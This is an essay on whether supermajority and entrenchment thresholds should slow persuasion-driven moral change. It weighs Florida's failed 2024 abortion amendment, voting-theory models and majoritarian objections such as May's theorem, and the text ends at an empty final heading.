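# Supermajority and Entrenchment Rules as a Brake on Persuasion-Driven Moral Change

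## How supermajority and entrenchment rules work, and why persuasion raises the question

A supermajority rule lets a change pass only if it wins a set share of the votes above one half, such as 60 percent or two thirds. Under simple majority rule, the option with more votes wins. Legislatures, churches, associations and the drafters of constitutions use supermajority rules for decisions they want to make hard to change. Some of those decisions concern moral norms, meaning rules about what is right, wrong, owed or permitted. Some people now defend high thresholds as a safeguard against persuasion. They worry that a skilled campaign, helped by AI systems that write persuasive text cheaply, could lead a community to accept a moral norm that it has no good reason to adopt. Majoritarians reply that a high threshold favors the existing norm and gives a veto to the people who benefit from that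 norm.

### A 57 percent majority that lost

On November 5, 2024, Florida voted on a constitutional amendment to create a right to abortion before viability (roughly, when a fetus could survive outside the womb) or whenever the patient's health required it. Ballotpedia's *Florida Amendment 4, Right to Abortion Initiative (2024)* reports a certified count of 6,070,758 votes for and 4,548,379 against, or 57.17 percent to 42.83. The amendment failed because Florida requires 60 percent to amend its constitution. CBS News reported that the state's six-week abortion ban would remain law. Fortune (2024) noted that most American states require a simple majority. Under that rule, the same count would have passed the amendment.

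Given the number of votes cast, the amendment needed 6,371,483 in favour and fell about 300,000 short. Opponents needed 4,247,655 votes to block it and had about 300,000 to spare. The smallest group whose votes can stop a change is called the blocking minority. That group decided the outcome, as campaigners knew it would. Life First PC, one of the committees opposing the amendment, asked for help to "turn out 40.1% of voters to vote NO".

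The six-week ban was the default, the option that prevails when no change passes, but it was recent. Before 2022, abortion was legal in Florida until 24 weeks. The legislature passed the six-week ban in 2023, and it took effect on May 1, 2024, a month after the state supreme court reversed its own 1989 ruling that the right to privacy covered abortion. When the threshold protected the ban in November, the ban had been in force for six months. It resulted from a statute and a court decision, neither of which needed the approval of 60 percent of voters. The threshold still left the legislature free to repeal the ban. *Amendment 4 fails to get 60% required for passage* (Perry and Llanos, 2024) reported that the Yes campaign's director called on the legislature to do so the night the amendment failed.

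### Blocking minorities, and what the percentage is a percentage of

If a change needs at least a share *q* of the votes, opponents can stop it with anything above 1 − *q*. Each vote against then offsets *q*/(1 − *q*) votes in favour. For a body in which 100 people vote:

| Threshold | Votes for that pass a change | Votes against that block it | Votes for needed per vote against |
|---|---|---|---|
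| Simple majority | 51 | 50 | just over 1 |
| 55 percent | 55 | 46 | 1.22 |
| 60 percent | 60 | 41 | 1.5 |
| Two thirds | 67 | 34 | 2 |
| Three quarters | 75 | 26 | 3 |

The weight of an opposing vote, in the last column, rises faster than the threshold, in the first. Raising the threshold from 60 to 75 percent doubles that weight.

As Vermeule (2005) writes in *Submajority Rules*, supermajority rules "empower a minority to block change", but they do not let that minority make changes of its own. Florida's 42.83 percent could keep the ban but could not have written a stricter one into the constitution. The rule therefore treats the two options differently, which violates what voting theorists call neutrality. A symmetrical supermajority rule avoids this by requiring the higher share of both options, so that neither wins by default. However, Goodin and List (2006) point out in *Special majorities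 rationalized* that such a rule often yields no verdict. It would have yielded none in Florida, since neither side reached 60 percent. Because some abortion law must still apply, a court or another body would have had to supply one.

The effect of a threshold also depends on which people it counts. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, distinguishes the multiplier in a voting rule (a majority, two thirds) from the multiplicand, the group to which that fraction applies, such as the votes cast or all the members entitled to vote. In an example on Oxford University Press's blog, 40 members of a 100-member legislature vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 stay away or abstain. The bill passes under a rule that requires a majority of votes cast, but fails under one that requires a majority of all members, which is 51.

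Florida measures its thresholds against different totals within a single article of its constitution. Ballotpedia's *Article XI, Florida Constitution* requires 60 percent of those voting on the measure for an ordinary amendment, two thirds of everyone voting in the election for an amendment that imposes a new state tax or fee, and three fifths of the membership of each house for a proposal from the legislature. The abortion amendment won 57 percent of those voting on it, which was about 55 percent of everyone who voted that day and 43.5 percent of the 13,949,168 registered voters reported in CBS News' *Nearly 11 million ballots cast in Florida 2024 election for 78.76% turnout* (2024). If the rule had required 60 percent of registered voters, the amendment would have needed almost 79 percent of those who voted on it.

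Thresholds that count the whole electorate or the whole membership are very hard to meet. *Amendment 3* (2006), a paper from Florida TaxWatch, an advocacy group that wanted the 60 percent rule, counted 103 amendments passed in Florida between 1970 and 2004. Only ten had the votes of more than half the registered electorate. Under such a threshold, an abstention works as a vote against, so a persuader who wants to keep the old norm doesn't need to change anyone's mind if enough people lose interest and don't vote.

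Entrenchment means making a norm harder to repeal than an ordinary decision, up to forbidding repeal altogether. It often accompanies a supermajority rule but need not, since a body could require 60 percent to adopt a norm and a bare majority to drop it. Florida requires 60 percent to amend any part of its constitution, so the abortion right, if adopted, would also have taken 60 percent to remove. Repealing the threshold itself would take 60 percent too, although voters adopted it in 2006 under simple majority rule, with 57.78 percent in favor according to Ballotpedia's *Florida Amendment 3, 60% Majority Requirement for Constitutional Amendments Amendment (2006)*. The 42.22 percent who voted against it were too few to defeat it then, but the same share of voters could block its repeal today.

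### Where communities vote on moral norms, and where they do not

Formal votes settle moral norms in many settings. Voters decide questions about abortion or the treatment of animals in referendums. Legislatures vote on assisted dying and capital punishment, church synods on whom to ordain and whom to marry, and professional associations on what their codes of conduct permit. High thresholds are common in these settings. In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg finds them in almost every constitution's rules for adoption and amendment, in the three-fifths vote that ends debate in the United States Senate, and in school boards, universities and homeowners' associations.

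Much moral change never comes to a vote. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, a 2022 review of the philosophical literature by Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, describes moral revolutions as collective changes in both attitudes and practices. One book it discusses, by Robert Baker, distinguishes changes that dissidents set out to bring about from "drift", in which a community's morality is transformed without anyone campaigning for it. Another, by Kwame Anthony Appiah, traces the end of duelling to a new idea of what a gentleman's honour required. Dan Lowe defines a moral revolution as a change in which a substantial majority comes to accept a general moral belief that a substantial majority used to reject. That resembles a supermajority rule, except that nobody counts the believers and no minority can veto the result.

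A threshold can therefore slow only the formal adoption of a norm, which comes late in the process. A persuader who changes how people speak about animals, or what they expect of a spouse, may get most of what they wanted without a vote, and by the time a vote is held, there may already be enough support to pass the measure. Formal adoption still matters because courts can then enforce the norm with penalties, even on people who were never persuaded, and because new laws replace older rules that conflict with them.

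### Why a convincing argument may deserve little trust

The case for slowing persuasion-driven moral change begins with the individual listener, who may be unable to refute an argument and still have good reason not to act on it. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander named this predicament in a 2013 essay, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he later reposted, slightly edited, on his blog, Slate Star Codex.

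Alexander's example is Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. As a young man, Alexander read Velikovsky and found him obviously right. Then he found the rebuttals obviously right, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose cases each seemed unanswerable but contradicted one another, so at least some had to be false. He concluded that his finding an argument about ancient history convincing was no evidence that it was true, and he chose to side with the professors of archaeology.

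By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears a convincing argument should multiply the prior odds that its conclusion is true by the chance of meeting so convincing an argument if the conclusion is true, divided by the chance of meeting one if it is false. For example, a listener might give a claim a 20 percent chance of being true, or odds of one to four. If 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones come with convincing arguments, the ratio of these two chances is four, and the listener should move to even odds. If skilled advocates can make 80 percent of false claims convincing too, the ratio is one, and the listener should stay at 20 percent, however good the argument sounds. An AI system that can write a fluent case for either side of a moral question pushes the ratio towards one, though how many votes such writing changes is a separate, empirical question.

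Alexander thinks most people are right to refuse to let anyone argue them into beliefs that sound weird, and he calls this habit a useful "social safety valve". He describes medicine as working the same way. Doctors don't trust a plausible finding until it has survived repeated studies and reviews, and medicine has bodies whose job is to sift through that evidence.

A high threshold can serve as a cruder, collective version of the same caution. An assembly can hardly avoid hearing arguments, but it can decline to act on a narrow majority. Suppose that 47 percent of a community would favour a new norm after careful thought, and that a clever campaign adds five points. The norm passes with 52 percent under simple majority rule but fails under a 60 percent rule. The drawback is that the 60 percent rule would also block a norm that 58 percent would favour after careful thought, without any campaign.

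Two differences weaken the comparison between the cautious listener and the cautious community. Alexander fell back on the archaeologists, whom he had some reason to trust, while a community under a supermajority rule falls back on the default, which may be ancient and well tested or may be six months old. The listener also distrusts clever arguments from every side, while a supermajority threshold works only against arguments for change. In Florida, both sides tried to persuade voters. The amendment's sponsor raised $100 million, Perry and Llanos reported, while Governor Ron DeSantis's administration accused the sponsor of petition fraud, threatened criminal charges against broadcasters who aired one of its advertisements, and put up a webpage calling the amendment a threat to women's safety. If the administration's efforts moved any votes to its side, the 60 percent rule made those votes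 count for more than votes for the amendment.

Alexander concedes that this learned helplessness has another drawback. People without it are more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists, he writes, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. Florida's first constitution, drafted in 1838, affirmed slavery and prohibited emancipation. A community that distrusted every persuasive argument against its existing norms would have kept those clauses.

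### Filter or shield

Some people see a supermajority threshold as a filter on rhetoric. Florida TaxWatch argued in 2006 that interest groups could pay for campaigns that "may misrepresent or deceive voters", and that a 60 percent rule would require them to win acceptance from a wider range of people. It cited a poll in which 72 percent of Floridians attributed ballot initiatives to well-funded special interests and 75 percent found the wording of amendments generally confusing. TaxWatch reported in a footnote that 50 percent of respondents in the same poll opposed a higher threshold and 42 percent supported one.

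Others think these rules protect incumbents, the people who hold power or benefit under the existing norm. Axios' *Why Florida requires 60% approval for constitutional amendments* (2024) reports that the state's Republican legislature put the 60 percent rule on the ballot, backed by the Chamber of Commerce and the sugar industry, after voters had repeatedly passed measures that state officials and business leaders opposed. Carl Hiaasen, then a columnist at the *Miami Herald*, wrote that the rule's promoters wanted to stop grassroots movements that threatened their control of the state capital. Both views reappeared on election night in 2024, when the No campaign called the abortion amendment "intentionally deceptive" and the Yes campaign's director said that a minority had decided the outcome.

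But a blocking minority sometimes protects people with little power. In November 2008, California's voters amended the state constitution to end same-sex marriage, with 52.3 percent in favor, six months after the state supreme court had allowed it. If the amendment had needed 60 percent, gay couples there would have kept the right to marry. Schwartzberg uses this case but still warns vulnerable minorities against relying on such rules, because a minority veto can block new rights as easily as it preserves old ones.

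Florida's record provides some evidence for each side. Florida TaxWatch counted 103 amendments passed between 1970 and 2004, of which 19 would have failed at 60 percent and 40 at two thirds, although sponsors facing a higher threshold would presumably have campaigned differently. One of the 19 ordered a high-speed railway, which voters repealed after seeing the costs, as one would expect if salesmanship had carried the measure. Another, from 2002, made it illegal to confine or tether a pregnant pig. It became the favourite example of constitutional clutter among supporters of the 60 percent rule. Anyone who thinks a sow is owed room to turn around would see it as a sound moral norm that a 60 percent rule would have blocked, to the benefit of farms that kept sows in crates.

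## The case for requiring more than a majority

Defenders of high thresholds usually start from the idea that some collective mistakes are worse than others. Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave this idea its classic form in the chapter "Voting" of *The Social Contract* (1762). He wrote that the nearer an assembly comes to unanimity, the more the general will (roughly, what citizens want for the common good) prevails in it, while long quarrels are a sign that private interests have taken over. He offered two rules for choosing a threshold between a tie and unanimity. The "more grave and important" a question is (in the Standard Ebooks translation), the nearer to unanimity the winning opinion should come. The more urgent a matter is, the smaller the margin may be.

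A moral question can be both grave, which favors requiring near-unanimity, and urgent, which favors a bare majority. Whether to abolish slavery was as grave a question as a legislature could face, and it was urgent for everyone enslaved. Rousseau also didn't think that agreement always reflects the general will. According to the study guide SparkNotes, he warned that people living under a tyrant may vote unanimously out of fear or flattery.

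In *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity*, the economists Pongou and Tondji (2020) analyze mathematically Rousseau's rule that graver decisions should require larger majorities. They measure a decision's importance by how many areas of social life it affects, or how many alternatives compete, and look for the lowest threshold that produces a stable and efficient result. When an assembly votes once on a challenger to the existing policy, that threshold rises with importance, as Rousseau expected. When members can amend proposals before the final vote, and have a definite preference between any two alternatives, simple majority rule is best however important the decision. But this measure ignores how much harm a wrong decision would do, which is most of what people mean by gravity.

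### Costs imposed on the outvoted

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock put that harm at the center of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions," they describe a town that pays for street repairs out of a property tax. A resident who can order a repair compares the benefit with his own small share of the bill and ignores what everyone else pays.

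A majority can vote itself benefits that are worth less than they cost, because the minority shares the bill. In a town of 100 households, suppose that repairing the street outside one household costs $100 and is worth $60 to that household, and that all households split the bill equally. Under simple majority rule, 51 households can vote to repair only their own streets. The bill is $5,100, or $51 per household. Each household in the majority gains $9, each of the other 49 loses $51, and the town has spent $5,100 on repairs worth $3,060. Under a two-thirds rule, the coalition would need 67 households, which would raise the bill to $67 per household. No household would join, because its repair is worth only $60.

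Buchanan and Tullock use the term "external cost" for the harm a decision does to people who did not agree to it. A higher threshold lowers the external costs each person can expect, and they argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that only unanimity minimizes them. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they explain that a rational person would still accept less than unanimity because reaching agreement takes time and bargaining, and more of both as the required share grows. The best threshold minimizes the sum of external costs and decision-making costs. Simple majority has no special standing in this scheme, and the Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) describes Buchanan as treating it as one of many justifiable rules.

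The argument also applies to moral norms, because a community that bans meat by 51 votes to 49 puts much of the burden on people who voted against the ban. But keeping an existing norm also burdens people, who may never have been asked for their consent. If slavery is legal and abolition needs unanimity, one slaveholder can keep every slave in bondage. The political scientist Douglas Rae (1975) argued that fully consensual decision-making is logically impossible, because people remain vulnerable to the authority of others under any rule.

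The case for requiring more than a majority is considerably weaker if we also count the loss from worthwhile changes that fail. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, describe Guttman's (1998) reply to Buchanan and Tullock. Guttman added this loss to the harm from bad changes that pass, and found that simple majority rule minimizes the total when the situation is symmetrical. A defender of high thresholds therefore has to show that the situation is asymmetrical.

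### Norms that are hard to repeal

John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, two American legal scholars, argue that constitutional provisions need to be of higher quality than ordinary laws because they constrain government for long periods and only a supermajority can repeal them. A legislature can repeal ordinary laws more easily. In their view, requiring a supermajority to enact constitutional provisions helps to secure that quality. Rappaport, who sets out the argument briefly in Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, accepts that such a rule favors the default but holds that this only needs to be justified.

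He and McGinnis also defend a supermajority rule for spending laws. They argue that special interests push harder for spending than other people do, and that the threshold offsets their influence. The same reasoning would support a threshold to offset persuaders' influence if persuaders pushed mainly for new norms, but in Florida they pushed hard on both sides.

Their argument about quality explains why adoption should be hard if repeal is hard. Making repeal hard in the first place needs a separate defense of precommitment, the practice of restricting one's own future choices. If a bare majority could repeal a bad norm, the norm would do less damage and the community would not need to be as careful in adopting it.

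Wide agreement is also an imperfect sign that a proposal is good. A supermajority rule screens out proposals that appeal to only one camp, which is an advantage when the camps include everyone the norm affects. But a proposal can appeal to every camp because the people it harms have no vote, as was the case for enslaved people when Florida's slavery clauses were drafted in 1838.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

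A short calculation shows how unequal the two mistakes must be to justify a given standard. Let *W* be the cost of adopting a norm that is wrong, *M* the cost of missing one that is right, and *p* the probability that the proposed norm is right. Adopting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Adoption is the better bet when the first cost is smaller than the second, which happens when

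*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If adopting a wrong norm does 3 units of harm and rejecting a right one does 1, the community should require a probability of 0.75 that a norm is right before adopting it. At a probability of 0.7, the expected harm is 0.9 from adopting and 0.7 from rejecting, so the community should reject the norm even though it is probably right. At 0.8, the expected harm is 0.6 from adopting and 0.8 from rejecting, so it should adopt the norm.

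Reversing the costs gives a standard of 0.25. A community that thought a proposed norm only 30 percent likely to be right should then adopt it, because rejecting it would have an expected cost of 0.9 and adopting it 0.7. Someone who believes an existing practice may be gravely wrong and modestly inconvenient to give up can use the formula to argue for a standard well below one half. Confining a pregnant sow for months might be such a practice.

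The standard applies to a probability, and how well votes indicate that probability is a separate question. In one special case, though, the formula gives a share of votes directly. Suppose every voter knows whether a change would help or harm them, each loser loses *W*, and each winner gains *M*. Total gains then exceed total losses when the winners' share of the electorate is above *W*/(*W* + *M*). Messner and Polborn's simplest model works this way. When each winner gains more than each loser loses, the calculation can favor a threshold below one half, although they note that such rules have stability problems. If 25 percent of voters could adopt a norm, another 25 percent could repeal it the next day.

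People seem reluctant to follow this logic in either direction. In the economics experiment *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, participants learned how gains and losses from a project were distributed before they learned their own, and then proposed a voting rule. They chose more extreme rules when the distribution was more lopsided, but still stayed too close to balanced rules. This protected minorities too little and substantially reduced welfare.

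The harder problem is that people who disagree about a norm usually disagree about *W* and *M* as well. In Florida, a voter who believed that abortion kills a person would have put *W* far above *M*, while one who believed that the ban endangered women would have put *M* far above *W*. The formula cannot settle that dispute. Applying a single standard of 0.6 to every amendment would mean assuming, before anyone had proposed a norm, that wrongly adopting it would be one and a half times as bad as wrongly rejecting it.

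The formula also does not support a high threshold for repeal. Suppose again that having a wrong norm does three times as much harm as lacking a right one. The community should then keep the norm only while it is at least 75 percent sure the norm is right. If new doubts lower its confidence to 70 percent, it should repeal the norm, even though the norm is still more likely right than wrong. Unequal harms of this kind justify making a norm hard to adopt but easy to repeal. To justify a high threshold for both, one must show that change itself also does harm.

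### Changes that voters cannot take back

The usual reason given for requiring more than a majority is that some decisions are irreversible. Messner and Polborn ask how a group should vote on a permanent change when its members are still finding out whether the change suits them. Their earlier working paper, *The Option to Wait in Collective Decisions* (2008), gives the example of an economics department that can hire a candidate now or keep the post open for another year.

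Their model has two periods. In each one, every voter has an even chance of winning or losing from the change. Winners gain 1 − *c* and losers lose *c*, where *c* is between 0 and 1, so a higher *c* means smaller gains and larger losses. At the first vote, people know whether they would win or lose in the first period but not in the second. If they adopt the change, it stays for both periods. If they reject it, they learn their new positions and vote again under the same threshold. The group chooses its threshold before anyone knows *c*, treating every value as equally likely.

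If the first vote were final, simple majority rule would be best, because the stakes of winners and losers balance on average. But the prospect of a second vote distorts the first, because under simple majority rule a change that fails has about an even chance of passing the next time. People who would lose from a change now therefore vote against some very good changes, hoping to get them later, when they may have become winners. People who would win now vote for some changes that they expect to leave them worse off over the two periods, because the change may pass later anyway and they might as well have the early gains.

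A supermajority rule removes both temptations. In a large electorate, about half of the voters are winners in any period, so a change that needs 60 percent and fails once will almost certainly fail again. Losers therefore have no reason to wait, and winners have little to fear from waiting. Only changes with *c* up to about one quarter pass, and they pass unanimously because even today's losers expect to gain overall. For a very large electorate, Messner and Polborn's formulas give an average gain per voter of about 0.19 under a supermajority rule and 0.10 under simple majority rule. Simple majority is the worst of all the available rules, including unanimity. The best threshold lies between 7/11, or about 64 percent, and roughly two thirds.

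Messner and Polborn find that this advantage survives even when voters can undo the change, provided that repeal needs the same supermajority as adoption. They put the best threshold in that case between 64 and 75 percent. With simple majority rule and easy reversal, people vote only on their interests in the current period, and whichever side is slightly larger adopts or repeals the change, whatever the stakes. A supermajority rule makes the first decision stick, so people have to weigh the later period too. The original reason for the threshold was the worry that a community might get stuck with a mistake, but here the threshold helps because it makes decisions hard to reverse.

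Moldovanu and Rosar (2019), in *Brexit*, find that the best voting threshold depends on whether the decision can be reversed. In their model, each winner gains as much as each loser loses, so the option with more winners does more good, and simple majority rule is best when voters can reverse either choice. If one option is permanent, the other has extra value because the community can decide again later. Suppose that every split between winners and losers is equally likely in each period and that people value the next period's benefits at 90 percent of today's. Their formula then puts the best threshold for the permanent option at 76 percent. If people value the next period's benefits at half of today's, the threshold falls to 59 percent. They also find that setting the threshold too low can do much more harm than setting it too high.

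These results depend on voters not knowing which side they will be on later. Messner and Polborn say that their model fits poorly where people do know, as with racial or gender quotas for jobs. In the working paper, they calculate that for a group of 15 voters, a two-thirds rule is best until each voter has about a 64 percent chance of being on the same side in both periods. A 60 percent rule is best from there to about 92 percent, and a simple majority is best above that. Many moral disputes are close to this last case. A gay couple who want to marry already know whether a ban harms them. Assisted dying fits the model better, since few healthy people can be sure whether they will want it.

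In the models, voters can also safely keep the default while they learn. But an unjust norm can do permanent harm in the meantime. A legislature that abolishes capital punishment can restore it later, whereas no later vote can undo the executions carried out before abolition. Abolition is therefore easier to reverse than delay, even though it changes the law. If irreversibility is the reason for requiring a supermajority, then supporters of capital punishment should need one to keep it.

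### Passing enthusiasm and lasting compliance

A community may regret a decision it makes while emotions are high, even if it can reverse it. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, with 51.9 percent in favor, the economist Kenneth Rogoff objected that such a thin margin might exist "only during a brief window of emotion". The biologist Richard Dawkins said the decision should have required at least a two-thirds majority. Moldovanu and Rosar, who quote both men, note that Montenegro required 55 percent in its 2006 independence referendum.

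Haste can also come from bargaining inside the group. Chan and Suen (2012), in *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?*, study groups that must decide when to stop deliberating. Members who want to settle on their favored option look for allies among colleagues who are impatient or have little at stake. As some members become ready to stop, others have more reason to stop too, and under majority rule one very impatient member can rush the whole group into a decision. A supermajority rule can prevent this without letting one extremely patient member prolong deliberation forever. It also means that a persuader who recruits bored or hurried voters needs more than the few who could be enough under majority rule.

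This protection applies only when a norm is adopted. Suppose a wave of enthusiasm lifts support for a norm to 62 percent, and support then settles at 45 percent. If both adoption and repeal need 60 percent, the norm passes during the wave and stays, because the 55 percent who now oppose it are too few to remove it. Under simple majority rule, they could repeal it. Dawkins complained that today's voters have no right to bind later generations to their passing whims, and a high threshold for repeal makes such decisions harder for those generations to reverse.

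The argument from compliance is that a norm is easier to enforce when fewer people oppose it. A community has too few police and inspectors to enforce most moral norms against people who reject them, so it relies on willing officials, habit and the disapproval of neighbors. If a norm passes with 51 percent of the vote, almost half of the voters start out opposed, and some will evade it or campaign to overturn it. Shortly before the British referendum, Nigel Farage, a leader of the campaign to leave, warned that he would treat a 52–48 defeat as "unfinished business". A two-thirds requirement limits the initial opposition to a third of the voters.

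Voluntary organizations seem to value this kind of stability. In *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, a critical review of her book, the law professor Eric Posner observes that nearly all clubs, corporations and nonprofits use supermajority rules. He thinks they do so to stay stable and to stop what he calls "situational majorities" from taking what belongs to minorities. Their use of these rules is fair evidence that members expect to benefit from them. But members who dislike a club's rules can leave much more easily than people can escape a law that forbids them to marry.

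A threshold also affects only which norm dissenters have to live under, not how much disagreement there is in a community. Under simple majority rule with full turnout, up to half of voters can oppose the existing norm and still be unable to replace it, while under a 60 percent rule, almost 60 percent can. If people comply less with norms they reject, the threshold improves compliance with new norms that pass but worsens compliance with old norms that have lost support.

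## May's theorem and the majoritarian objection

Majoritarians think that Florida's 57 percent should have won. Their best-known formal argument comes from the mathematician Kenneth May, who proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952) that when a group chooses between two options, simple majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions, each of which seems reasonable in a democracy.

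### Four conditions and a short proof

May's conditions are:

- The rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes (decisiveness).
- The result depends on how many people vote each way, not on which people they are (anonymity).
- If every voter switched sides, the result would switch too (neutrality).
- If an option is tied or winning, and one voter moves towards it while nobody else changes, that option wins (positive responsiveness).

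*Kenneth O. May* (Hansen 2009) sets out the proof in steps, which can be illustrated with 100 voters and no abstentions. Anonymity means that only the totals matter, so every 50–50 split must have the same result. Suppose a norm passed at 50–50. If all 100 voters switched sides, neutrality would require it to fail. But the split would still be 50–50, so the norm would also have to pass. Assuming that the norm failed at 50–50 leads to the same contradiction. Equal totals must therefore produce a tie.

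Now suppose one opponent changes her mind. The count becomes 51 to 49, and positive responsiveness requires the norm to pass. It must also pass at every higher total, because each extra vote goes to an option that is already winning. Neutrality then requires the norm to fail whenever its opponents are ahead, so the rule must be simple majority rule.

Hansen also shows that none of the four conditions is redundant by giving, for each one, a rule that violates it but satisfies the other three. Counting one person's vote twice violates only anonymity. Requiring unanimity for either option violates only positive responsiveness, because one changed vote can't break a 50–50 tie. Requiring two thirds for one of the options violates only neutrality.

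A 60 percent rule breaks neutrality too. If 55 people vote for a norm and 45 against, the norm fails. If all 100 switch sides, so that 45 are for it and 55 against, it fails again. A neutral rule would have reversed the result. The 60 percent rule meets the other three conditions, since it gives a result for every vote total, that result does not depend on who cast which vote, and a norm never fails because it gained support.

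The theorem covers only two options. With more than two, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out, other methods also meet May's conditions, including plurality voting and adding up each voter's rankings. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) adds conditions that, in elections with three options, narrow the choice to the winners under Minimax, a method that favors the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Votes on moral norms usually have two options because someone has already ruled out the others. A Floridian who wanted to allow abortion until 15 weeks had to choose between an amendment protecting it until viability and a ban from six weeks. Simple majority rule would have been neutral between those two, but it would not have helped options left off the ballot.

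### From equal options to equal voters

*On the Robustness of Majority Rule* links anonymity to voting equality among citizens, and defends neutrality as a natural requirement in representative democracy because it rules out procedural discrimination against candidates. This defense doesn't carry over directly to moral norms, because a rule that makes a norm hard to adopt doesn't wrong the norm as a biased rule can wrong a candidate. Majoritarians therefore need to show that a bias against a norm is also a bias against voters.

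Supermajority rules give a vote against a change more weight than a vote for it. Under a 60 percent rule, one vote against offsets one and a half votes in favor. Goodin and List quote Reimer, who complained in 1951 that such rules give the views of each minority member more weight than those of each majority member. The political scientist Anthony McGann, drawing on Douglas Rae, argues that because the default suits some people better than others, a rule that privileges the default in effect privileges those people. Such a rule can protect some groups, but it cannot privilege every group over every other.

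Przeworski (2009) observes in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations* that simple majority rule also maximizes the share of people who like the collective decision. Under that rule, 57 percent of those voting on the Florida amendment would have got the outcome they voted for, rather than 43 percent. Goodin and List cite a related result by Rae and Michael Taylor, that simple majority rule gives each voter the best chance of being on the winning side if any two voters are as likely to agree as to disagree. That condition fails when a community has lasting factions, as communities often do in moral disputes. Someone in a permanent minority gains little from a rule that would give her good odds in a community without factions.

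Schwartzberg argues that a democracy should presume that its citizens' judgments, including those about their own interests, have equal merit. A rule that weighs those judgments unequally fails to treat citizens with equal respect, which she calls an affront to their dignity. Her argument also draws on the history of supermajority rules, which spread as an alternative to unanimity, notably in papal elections, where they allowed for human error and persistent disagreement among the cardinals. She writes that people did not come to rely on these rules mainly to restrain majorities until the last two centuries, and she thinks they are too blunt for that task.

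One of her cases illustrates that bluntness. In 2004, British Columbia asked 160 citizens, chosen almost at random, to recommend a new electoral system. They spent six weekends learning, attended public hearings, and deliberated for another six weekends. Their proposal won 57.7 percent of the vote in 2005 and majorities in 77 of the 79 districts, but it failed because the government had required 60 percent. Anyone who defends high thresholds out of worry about slick campaigns should find this result awkward, because the citizens had developed their proposal in roughly the way such a person would want, and the government did not lower the threshold to reflect that.

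Schwartzberg accepts a bias in some cases, such as jury trials and a limited set of civil and political rights that protect people's ability to form critical judgments. Elsewhere she prefers procedures that give majorities time to reflect. Her exceptions weaken the claim that unequal weights are disrespectful in themselves. A rule that lets a few jurors prevent a conviction gives their votes more effect because convicting an innocent person is such a serious wrong, not because those jurors are wiser than the others. Jurors who lose to such a minority can accept this reason without feeling insulted. Voters who lose to a 43 percent minority are also entitled to ask for a reason, and the fact that the ban already existed would be a weak one.

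### Whether high thresholds protect minorities

Supporters of high thresholds often answer that minorities need protection and that equal votes do not provide it. McGann thinks simple majority rule protects them better. In one of his examples, eight voters form factions of three, three and two. Under simple majority rule, a proposal needs five votes, so any two factions can pass it, and the smallest has as much bargaining power as the others. If the threshold rises to six, a proposal needs both larger factions and no one else, so the smallest loses all its influence. A threshold of seven would give it a veto, because no two factions together have seven votes, but the veto would be useful only to a faction that could accept the default.

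He also proves that raising the threshold never improves the worst outcome a person could be stuck with, meaning one that she could not overturn by joining a large enough coalition of other voters. A higher threshold can make this worst case worse, because she needs more allies to escape it. People who did not know their own future interests, and who wanted above all to avoid the worst, would therefore choose simple majority rule. The drawback is that other people can also form coalitions to overturn outcomes that she values.

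McGann expects this instability to restrain majorities. A group shut out of a governing coalition can offer one of the coalition's members a better deal in return for the one thing the group cannot do without. A majority that expects to need new partners has a reason not to treat any group too harshly. He cites the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Norway as stable countries where parties share power and parliaments decide by majority with few outside checks. Przeworski relies on McGann's *The Logic of Democracy* (2006) for the claim that countries with a single chamber and no outside veto seem no more prone to violate rights than others.

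These countries differ in many ways besides their voting rules, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The bargaining argument also depends on deciding several issues together, as a legislature does. In a referendum, the losing side has nothing to trade. Even Buchanan and Tullock, who favored high thresholds, recognized this difference. They imagined a national referendum to deny Southern Democrats free radio time and thought it might pass by simple majority. Congress, they thought, would never pass the same measure, because the Democrats' supporters would promise votes on other measures to stop it. Same-sex couples in California in 2008 likewise faced a popular vote, and they could not offer voters a concession on another question in return for keeping their right to marry.

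A threshold of 60 percent would have saved that right only because a court had already recognized it. If the same threshold had protected the earlier ban, it would have blocked a 55 percent vote to let the couples marry. McGann argues that people who write constitutions cannot know what the default will be decades later, because courts reinterpret laws, technology changes their effects, and people's values shift. Florida's limit on abortion, for example, fell from 24 weeks to six between 2022 and 2024. A minority that agrees to a high threshold because it likes the current default therefore risks entrenching a later default that it opposes.

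### The default could not win the vote either

Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, raised an objection in 1965 that does not depend on who benefits. If a change needs 60 percent because a bare majority is not good enough, the existing norm should have to meet the same standard, which it often could not. In Florida, 42.83 percent voted to keep the six-week ban. If the ban had needed 60 percent to stay, it would have fallen much further short than the amendment did. Barry concluded that the community should go by a simple majority where nobody has grounds for a presumption either way.

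In 1975, Rae rejected the obvious response that keeping a norm is not a decision and so needs no support. If a legislature declines to decide whether abortion is legal, abortion is still either permitted or forbidden. He challenged his readers to find a way of postponing the decision that they could explain to a pregnant woman, since the law applies to her in the meantime.

Barry and Rae show that the default needs a justification, but not that it never has one. Goodin and List accept presumptions where there are good grounds for them, as in criminal trials, and put the burden of justification on anyone who wants to treat the options differently. Supporters of a high threshold can meet this burden more easily when the threshold protects a particular norm than when it covers every future amendment. For a particular norm they can argue, for instance, that an error in one direction would be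 more harmful than an error in the other.

### What May's theorem leaves open

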